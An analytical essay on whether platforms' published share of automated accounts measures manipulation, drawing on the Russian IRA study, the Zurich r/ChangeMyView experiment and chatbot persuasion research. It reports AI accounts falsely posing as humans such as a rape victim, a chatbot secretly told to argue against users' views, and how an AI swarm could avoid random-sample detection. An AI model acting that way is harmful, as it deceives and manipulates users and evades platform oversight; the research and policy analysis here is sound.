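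### Automation without manipulation, and the reverse

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) places it among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats it as trickery, in which manipulators try to make people violate norms of belief, desire or emotion that the manipulators themselves accept. Someone who invents a crowd of supporters fits this account, because they know that a fake crowd is no reason to believe anything.

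The seventh premise uses "manipulation" in a narrower sense, covering only deception about who is speaking or how many agree. This leaves out guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail, all of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. The narrow sense is easier to apply, because an investigator can find out whether an account that claims to be a nurse's belongs to a real nurse without deciding whether its arguments are fair, which is much harder to judge. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with AI models, and needed an outside standard to tell good influence from bad, so they compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier polls whose participants had deliberated together.

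A bot that posts a river's water level every ten minutes makes 52,560 posts a year without manipulating anyone. A bot that posts a prayer every hour doesn't manipulate anyone either. An AI agent can even improve a discussion, as Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, using a bot that readers knew was AI. Human-written posts can also be manipulative. The Austrian agency's employees deceived readers with comments they typed themselves, and Russia's Internet Research Agency also relied on human staff.

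### How a swarm could leave the share unchanged

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. By their definition, the agents also adapt in real time to replies and platform signals, need little human oversight, and can work on several platforms at once.

Suppose a campaign wants a town to believe that its residents oppose a wind farm. Its automated agents work out who talks to whom, join a parents' group and a fishing forum, and spend months chatting about school lunches and fishing. Then one mentions noise, another worries about house prices, and others like both posts. The software tracks which versions draw sympathetic replies and writes more like them. Residents see objections from people who seem unconnected and reasonably treat the agreement as evidence,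 although it all comes from one operator. Schroeder and colleagues call the result a "synthetic consensus".

The effect on the published figure would be tiny. The earlier platform has 100 million active accounts, 5 million of them automated. If a campaign adds 1,000 agents, each posting ten times a day about a referendum that otherwise draws 20,000 posts a day, the agents write a third of all posts on the subject, but the automated share of accounts rises only from 5 to 5.001 percent. A random sample of 9,000 accounts would have less than a one in ten chance of including any of these agents. If the platform also removes a million spam accounts in the same quarter, the automated share falls to about 4 percent even though manipulation has increased.

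Reviewers might also mistake the sampled agent for a person. Harassment needs even fewer accounts. A few hundred agents could drive a journalist out of public life without visibly changing a platform-wide total.

Schroeder and colleagues distinguish documented trends from projections and present the harms to democracy as conditional. The harm a swarm would do depends on how much such campaigns change people's views, and the evidence on that is mixed.

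### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, these users' feeds contained an average of 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

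Exposure varied widely around the average. If the last month was as uneven as the whole campaign, the 1 percent of users who received 70 percent of the Russian posts had about 280 of them a day in their feeds, and everyone else had about one. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Donald Trump, saw roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents. One percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the Russian posts in people's feeds, so a count of accounts would have consisted almost entirely of accounts that produced only 11 percent of those posts.

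Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in users' opinions, sense of political polarisation or votes. They estimated the effect on Trump's vote at −0.18 percentage points, with a range from −1.15 to 0.78. For attitudes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) on all but one of 18 outcomes, but smaller effects remain possible. The study was observational, covered only Twitter and couldn't measure the damage done by Americans' reactions to the interference itself.

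The campaign relied on human labour and reached mostly people who already agreed with it. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that choose and adapt to their audience, but it is a good reason not to treat a large number of covert posts as proof of a large effect.

### The undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView

In the closest test of AI agents on a real platform, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. They used r/ChangeMyView, where members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view. The researchers randomly assigned each post to receive one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history.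 The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 18 percent of the personalised replies won a delta, compared with 17 percent of the generic replies, 9 percent of those from the specially trained model and 3 percent of human comments. The researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061 and may have removed more unpersuaded posters than persuaded ones. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of about 8 percent. That is still more than double the human rate, but the forum is designed to encourage the concessions that deltas mark, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a month later.

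In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release and found that 43 percent claimed a personal, professional or social identity, which for software is always false. The community's moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that one account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These comments meet the narrow definition of manipulation.

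An automated share would almost certainly have missed these accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed count 34 of them, and Reddit has about 121 million daily users, so a random sample of 9,000 users would have had roughly a 1 in 400 chance of including one. A researcher also reviewed every comment before it was posted, so all of the comments would count as human if the definition only requires that a person open the draft first. A covert campaign could hire a reviewer to have its posts counted as human too.

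According to the draft, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. By the time the moderators published their notice in April 2025, Reddit had removed all but 13 of the accounts for breaking its rules. But its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company hadn't known about the experiment. Reddit had apparently caught the accounts one at a time without noticing that they were connected.

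#### The ethical dispute

The researchers argued that telling users would have made the study impossible, that its importance justified breaking the community's rules, and that they had screened each comment for harm. The university's ethics committee had advised them in advance to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This advice wasn't binding. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent.

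The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without deceiving anyone, and that the Zurich team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The personalisation achieved little, since the 18 and 17 percent rates are statistically indistinguishable. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

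Few universities will now approve a similar experiment, so evidence about AI persuasion will come mostly from people who know they are taking part in a study.

### Open and hidden persuasion by chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

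The AI's advantage came from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An agent that poses as a person in a live chat faces similar limits. The limits matter less on a forum where people expect long replies hours later. The median Zurich comment was 226 words long. Even a tie with expert debaters would be useful to a campaign that can run thousands of agents at once.

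These effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a custom-built chatbot in their daily lives. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is compatible with no effect, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader set of questions,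 the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, far too small for the Russian study to have detected.

The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings did not change their views more than others did. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

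A campaign on a social platform doesn't have to wait for users to raise a subject, because the ranking system can put the campaign's posts in their feeds. The scarcity that Velez and colleagues found may therefore be less of an obstacle there. Unlike a single chatbot, agents can also imitate a crowd.

Both experiments concern private conversations in which software writes every reply, so the automated share of replies is 100 percent whether the chatbot is neutral or follows secret instructions. The deception also concerns the chatbot's purpose rather than its identity, which puts it at the edge of the narrow definition. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send chatbots the same prompts over time and look for answers that become more political.

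### Measures closer to manipulation

Four other measures might track manipulation on platforms more closely.

| Measure | Advantage over the plain share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views of political posts that went to undisclosed agents | Measures exposure on the subjects that matter most | Someone must define "political", and reviewers miss good imitations |
| Number of coordinated networks found | Includes troll farms run by people | Rises when investigators search harder |
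| Time from a network's first post to its removal | Shows how long a campaign could work | Leaves out networks that nobody finds |
| Verified incident reports | Describe tactics, targets and audience | Give no rate |

The share of political views that go to undisclosed agents is the measure closest to what a voter wants to know. If 9 of 9,000 sampled political views went to undisclosed agents, the estimate would be 0.1 percent, with a margin of about 0.07 percentage points. An average would still hide the kind of concentration that Eady and colleagues found, so platforms should also report the share for the most exposed 1 percent of users. A rule that uses the word "political" would raise the same First Amendment problem that defeated California's reporting law, though European regulators would have more freedom.

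Average time to removal can rise when detection improves. Suppose a platform removes ten networks after 30 days each, then uncovers one that has operated for three years. The average rises from 30 days to 127, although the platform has just made its most important find. The median would stay at 30 days, but it would not reflect the long-running network. Publishing each network's lifetime and total views would avoid both problems.

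Incident reports include details that totals leave out. The public AI Incident Database, for example, reprints the r/ChangeMyView moderators' notice, which lists the accounts and the personas they invented. Schroeder and colleagues want an impartial international body to verify such reports in serious cross-border cases. But the moderators learned of the accounts from the Zurich researchers who ran them, and the operators of a real campaign wouldn't disclose theirs.

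Jaidka and Ahmed argue that auditors should examine how AI systems build credibility as well as whether they are present. A platform could do some of this with the sample it already has, by recording how many of the automated posts claim personal details of a human life, such as a job, an illness or a hometown. This would distinguish an account that posts river gauge readings from one that poses as a rape victim.

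### Whether to publish the plain share anyway

The case for the plain share rests on exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is, and the results of Velez and colleagues suggest the same. An operator who wants a false majority needs many accounts, posts and likes, and automation is the cheapest way to get them. If the automated share of reactions, measured the same way, tripled in a year, false majorities would have become easier to build, even if nobody could say who was building them. The plain share also comes from a random sample of the whole service, so investigators don't need to know where to look, and no official has to decide which subjects are political.

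However, a falling share could falsely reassure people. In the referendum example, the platform could truthfully announce before the vote that automated accounts had fallen to 4 percent, and an auditor could confirm it. Many voters would conclude that 4 percent of what they read about the referendum came from software, when in fact a third did. Elmas cites an experiment in which labelling some content as AI-generated made nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic. A low official percentage might similarly make undetected agents more believable, although that experiment tested labels rather than statistics.

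The objection is stronger for the small, long-running campaigns aimed at particular groups that AI has made possible. The plain share can help detect a surge in cheap automation, so the seventh premise holds for manipulation that depends on volume. The premise fails for targeted manipulation, and a platform that publishes only the plain share should have to state next to the figure that it doesn't measure manipulation.

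### Suspicion of real people

A published percentage could also encourage false accusations that real people are bots. Elmas cites research showing that Twitter users increasingly used bot accusations to discredit and dehumanise people in political arguments. His own data on Botometer checks also suggest that politics plays a part, since people disproportionately checked accounts that posted about politics or cryptocurrency. Accounts with automatically generated names, the popular stereotype of a bot, made up 9.6 percent of those checked, compared with 8.8 percent of the background sample.

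Elmas also looked at accounts that at least five people checked on the same day. The median bot score was 0.48 for accounts that mostly replied to others and 0.67 for those that mostly retweeted. He suggests that when many people check a combative opponent, the account usually belongs to a human. In October 2022, Musk blamed a "bot attack" when users voted against his proposed peace terms for Ukraine. Later that month, checks concentrated on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of the Ukrainian presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak.

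It is less clear that publicity about bots causes suspicion. Botometer checks and Google searches for "twitter bots" were higher in the same broad periods, but their month-to-month changes were unrelated. An accurate figure might even protect people from false accusations, because if 5 percent of accounts are automated, someone who accuses accounts at random will be wrong 19 times out of 20. A figure such as 34.5 percent of posts is riskier, because an accuser can quote it in a political argument even if most of those posts are spam or weather reports. Platforms could reduce this misuse by reporting replies separately from other posts.

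Members of a particular community need to know about agents in that community. After the Zurich experiment became public, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A figure for all of Reddit couldn't answer that, and a sample from the community itself would help only a little. If reviewers examined 500 of 20,000 active commenters and found no agents, there could still be about 120 among the 20,000, more than three times as many as the Zurich team used.
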